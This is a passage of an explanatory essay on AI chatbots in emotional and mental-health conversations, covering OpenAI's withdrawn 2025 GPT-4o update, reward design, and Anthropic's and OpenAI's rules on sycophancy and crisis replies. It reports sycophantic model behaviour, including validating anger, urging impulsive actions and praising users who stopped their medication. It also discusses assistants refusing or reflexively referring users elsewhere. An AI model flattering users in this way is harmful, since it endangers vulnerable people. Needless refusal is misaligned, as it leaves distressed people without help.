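In *AI Chatbots and the Erosion of Therapeutic Discomfort* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), a therapist named Cohen argues that chatbots miss body language and, because developers train them to respond constantly, can't simply listen. Piatakhina Giré, another therapist, says that a therapist prompts the client with questions that draw on their history together and on the client's family and culture, whereas with ChatGPT the client does the prompting and the model has only what the client types, often while feeling a strong emotion.

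Each of the advantages in the table makes a different use of silence possible.

| What the therapist has | Silence it makes possible | What happens in a text chat |
|---|---|---|
| A visible face | Waiting for the client to go on | The user can't tell waiting from a crash, and the assistant can't see tears or boredom |
| An agreed treatment | Declining to reassure a client with OCD | The user gets no answer and doesn't know why |
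| A next appointment | Leaving a question open for a week | The user may never come back, or may ask someone else that night |
| Knowledge of the client's history | Not answering a question for the eleventh time | The first and eleventh requests can look identical |
| Consent to discomfort | Letting the client stay sad or afraid for a while | The user has agreed only to use an app |

In therapy, the client usually consents long before the therapist goes silent, so consent is easy to overlook. Roberto, the father with intrusive images of harming his son, knew why he was alone with the baby and what he was supposed to learn. If a chat assistant left a frightened stranger alone for ten minutes without this kind of agreement, the stranger would only go without help.

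Software could restore some of this. A person with OCD could work with their therapist on a standing instruction that tells the assistant not to answer repeated questions about contamination. The instruction would reflect an agreed treatment and the person's consent, and memory of past chats would provide some history. But the person could delete the instruction while panicking, whereas a therapist would want to discuss the change first. OpenAI has also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

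A therapist's next appointment is hard for a chat product to replace. A therapist can leave a question open because someone will return to it, but users without a therapist may have nobody to do that. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) attributes some of the demand for chatbots to a lack of providers and to insurance problems that leave many people without options.

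Cohen goes too far in writing that chatbots lack the human ability to challenge destructive patterns. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 held to its assessment when a user pushed back about their text messages. Developers can train a model to disagree, but it still can't see the user's face.

### One reply per message

When a chat program doesn't reply, users may think it has failed. One person who tried Jiang and colleagues' pausing program wondered whether it was broken, even though a status line explained the wait. A company that sells a chat product has a reason to avoid giving that impression.

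Reward training, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, also gives a model little chance to learn to stay silent. If the company rates only written responses, the model can learn that one reply is better than another, but not that no reply would have been better than both. It could still learn to reply very briefly, although graders tend to mark down very short replies.

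### Thumbs-up as a training signal

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

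A simplified formula shows how this could happen:

R = (1 − w)P + wT

Suppose the total reward for a reply is a weighted average of the main reward and the share of users who would give a thumbs-up, with weight w on the ratings. A user says they told their sister she was dead to them and asks whether they were right. "Yes, you were right" might score 0.5 on the main reward and 0.8 on ratings, while "What happened before you said it?" might score 0.7 and 0.4. The totals are then 0.5 + 0.3w and 0.7 − 0.3w, so training favours the question when w is below one third and the agreeable reply when w is above it. The formula and numbers are invented, but they show how a modest change in weighting could reverse a preference without anyone deciding that the model should flatter people.

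Ratings also come too early to measure the value of restraint. A user can rate a reply seconds after reading it, but may need months to find out whether breaking with a sister was a mistake. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's tests had much the same weakness as the training. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and the standard evaluations looked good. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and released it.

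The update reached all users on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI, the withdrawn model had gone beyond flattery to validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) reports that Reddit users compared replies, including "I am so proud of you," in which the model cheered on people who said they had stopped taking their medication.

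The two explanations differ on how new the use of ratings in training was. The first presents thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of training, while the second describes an additional reward introduced with this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought this was the first time the company had used such a reward and considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

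Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, has described a different source of pressure. According to The Decoder, he linked what he called "extreme sycophancy RLHF" to people's reactions to profiles that a chatbot had written about them. He had argued with his team about it until they showed him his own profile, which upset him too. This is one person's recollection, and OpenAI doesn't mention profiles in its account of the April update. Parakhin also said that users can't undo a model's learned flattery by turning off its memory, and that maintaining a separate, more direct model was too expensive.

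After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases, let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials looked good, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. These changes are sensible, but long-term satisfaction isn't the same as benefit. Hailey, the anxious woman in Armstrong's case report, used ChatGPT more and more for two years while her confidence in her own judgement fell.

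### The model people wanted back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to Willison's *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025), the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint among Reddit users. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and that they missed its "warmth and understanding". Others complained that GPT-5 gave shorter, less engaging answers, and TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) reports that some suspected cost-cutting.

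Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, relented within a day. He said in a post, which Willison reproduced on 8 August, that subscribers to the paid Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o and that the company would watch usage when deciding how long to offer older models. A week later, he promised a warmer GPT-5 and more control over its personality.

The evidence is too mixed to conclude that users rejected GPT-5 because it agreed with them less. Altman said that a fault in the system that chose between models had made GPT-5 seem much less capable on its first day. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 was also worse than GPT-4.1 at listening without giving advice, so some people may have missed being heard more than being flattered.

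Removing GPT-4o may also have hurt users. Someone who had relied on it during a bad year lost it overnight, without a goodbye or a way to resume. That is closer to abandonment than a cool reply is, and OpenAI could have avoided it by giving notice. However, Landymore reports that OpenAI has also admitted GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, so the old model may have been riskier for some of the people who wanted it back.

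### Settings for tone

Komando's *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (2026) says that since December 2025, ChatGPT has had five settings that control how it talks. Komando thinks most people have never opened them. *ChatGPT Personality Settings* (Life Happens!, 2026) lists tone, warmth, enthusiasm, emojis and structure.

None of these settings directly controls how readily the assistant agrees. A user could turn down the warmth, enthusiasm and emoji and still read "Yes, you were right". In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, approval still swayed people when it was written in a machine-like style. A cooler tone could even make approval more persuasive, because it may seem more impartial. Users can also write instructions asking for disagreement, but those who most want approval are probably the least likely to do so.

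The default matters more if few people change the settings, and OpenAI has continued to make it friendlier. In June 2026, it updated GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, to be more conversational and better at giving advice (Mirchandani, 2026, *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to*). Some users still say that ChatGPT flatters as much as ever, but a TechRadar reporter who tried five ways to make it flatter and agree came away with a different impression (*‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*). Five attempts are too few to settle the question, especially since sycophancy varies so much by topic.

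### What the companies' rules ask for

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The February 2025 version, which *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026) quotes, states that an assistant "shouldn't just say 'yes' to everything (like a sycophant)" and may politely push back when a request goes against the user's best interests. So OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy when it released the April 2025 update.

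OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes a few hard rules, which always apply, from defaults, which users and developers can change. Avoiding sycophancy is one of the defaults. The model can adjust its tone to suit the conversation without being asked, but it should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only on an explicit instruction, because these "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". So the model may answer the user with the sister more gently because they sound hurt, but it shouldn't change its verdict for that reason. OpenAI also commits to optimising replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

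Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Askell and Carlsmith, its main authors, want Claude to avoid flattery and to avoid encouraging reliance that isn't in the person's interest. They consider reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

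The constitution limits vagueness as well as flattery. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to engage critically "rather than giving empty validation", and they count deliberately noncommittal answers as dishonest if the purpose is to placate someone or avoid controversy. Claude may still keep an opinion to itself. An assistant that has been told only one sentence about the quarrel could therefore say "I can't tell yet whether it was right". But if it has heard the whole story and gives ten reflections in a row to avoid an argument, that probably wouldn't be acceptable.

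Kindness can also depend on what Claude mentions. Askell and Carlsmith imagine someone whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done, but it could point out that hindsight gives a clarity the owner didn't have at the time, and that their grief reflects how much they cared. This comforts the owner without false reassurance, much as Linehan's therapists validate a feeling without endorsing a mistaken belief.

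Another of the constitution's exercises applies well to the sister message. Because many people send Claude the same words, Anthropic suggests imagining a message coming from 1,000 different users and choosing the reply that works best as a policy. Asking "What happened before you said it?" would probably do little harm to most of them. "Yes, you were right" would suit those who had escaped abuse, but it might help others end a relationship over a trivial matter.

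A model may not behave as either document describes. OpenAI usually writes the Spec for behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and acknowledges that training can teach a model something different. Anthropic makes a similar admission, and it found sycophancy in a quarter of relationship chats, so the gap between described and actual behaviour can be large.

### When an assistant has to respond

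A therapist who is worried about a client's safety speaks up without waiting. Assistants need the same exception, and for some products it is now law. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. The law targets systems that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, so it may apply less clearly to a general assistant than to a companion app.

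A referral requirement obliges an operator to direct users to help, but lets it decide how the chatbot handles most of the conversation. The operator could display a helpline number and then either end the chat or let the chatbot keep agreeing with a despairing user.

Anthropic wants Claude to refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information whenever a life is at risk, even if the business using Claude has told it to stick to another subject. Users who just want to vent can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, as long as there are no signs of risk. OpenAI has extra principles for users under 18. Psychiatric Times mentions a lawsuit in which the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, alleges that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach".

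In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI reported how often such signs appear and how an updated GPT-5 responded to them. More than 170 clinicians contributed, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the models' replies.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Reduction in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as clinicians judged them | Automated score, August to October versions of GPT-5 |
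|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

These shares are small, but with the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in April 2025, 0.15% would be 750,000 people. The improvements are harder to interpret. OpenAI defined the desired behaviour, trained the model towards it and scored the results on deliberately difficult conversations. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, and none of the figures measure what happened to users afterwards.

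False alarms are also unavoidable when signs are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users with suicidal intent and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 users, 150 have such intent, and the detector flags 135 of them. It also flags about 1,000 others, so about 12% of the flagged users are at risk. That is above the 10% threshold that applies when silence would be nine times as bad as speaking needlessly, so a system should respond to every flagged user. About seven out of eight will get a safety message they don't need, which is a good reason to make the message kind and let the conversation continue.

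An assistant should also respond to a user in acute psychosis, but without agreeing with the delusion. In OpenAI's example, a terrified user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model reply acknowledges the fear, states plainly that no aircraft can do this, suggests calming exercises and encourages the user to contact a doctor, a friend or a crisis line. It ends by asking what feels most frightening.

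This reply is a good example of supporting someone without endorsing a delusion. But it is more than 300 words long, with headings and lists, and a person who feels under attack may not finish it. Describing the user as "paying very close attention" could also sound like praise for watching the sky. A shorter reply could have held back more while still contradicting the belief and offering help.

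### Refusing, referring and staying

The user with the sister might add, "I can't see the point of anything tonight." Helping the user is then more urgent than settling who was right. An assistant could respond in three ways.

| Approach | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't discuss this." | The user learns only that the assistant won't help |
| Referral alone | "Please contact a crisis line." | The user feels handed over, and may not call |
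| Staying without agreeing | "Let's leave the quarrel for now. Are you thinking about suicide? A crisis line can help tonight, and you can keep writing here while you contact them." | The user relies on the chat and doesn't contact anyone |

The third reply includes a referral, so little is lost by continuing the conversation. It also doesn't judge the sister. The chatbots in Moore and colleagues' logs didn't reliably do all of this. They acknowledged a suicidal user's pain more often than they discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help.

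Askell and Carlsmith worry that a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about "covering myself" than about the person's needs. They also reject the idea that an unhelpful reply is automatically safe. If Claude can't help with something, it should at least tell the user, who can then look elsewhere.

Most evidence on how distressed people react to a refusal is indirect. Halldorsson and Salkovskis, for example, heard about fear and repeated asking when others withheld reassurance. A refusal from a machine might hurt less because it isn't personal, or more because the user had turned to it after running out of people to ask.

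Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, tested a milder way of setting limits. They had 768 students read a description of an imaginary university chatbot, which for half of them included a warning that the chatbot was no substitute for diagnosis, therapy or crisis care, and that people in severe distress should contact a professional. Those students were much more aware of the chatbot's limits than the others, by almost one standard deviation. Greater awareness was associated with a lower risk of over-relying on the chatbot and a stronger intention to seek professional help.

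The first result is close to a reading comprehension check, since the students had just read about the limits. The other two are correlations between answers on the same questionnaire, so students who already favoured professional help may also have paid more attention to the warning. The experiment gives some support for explaining an assistant's limits early, while the user is calm, but it can't show how a refusal feels in a crisis because nobody in it asked for help and failed to get it.

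Ending the conversation goes further than refusing. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two Claude models this ability in its consumer apps, mainly as a precaution in case models have welfare that abusive chats could harm. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) limits it to extreme cases in which repeated attempts to redirect the user have failed, or in which the user asks Claude to end the chat. Claude isn't supposed to use it when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

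After Claude ends a chat, the user can start a new one at once, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Ending a chat therefore need not mean abandoning the user, although a distressed user might not notice these options. The rules would give Claude no reason to end a chat with someone who has OCD and has asked the same question twenty times. Claude could decline to answer again, explain why, and stay to talk about the fear.
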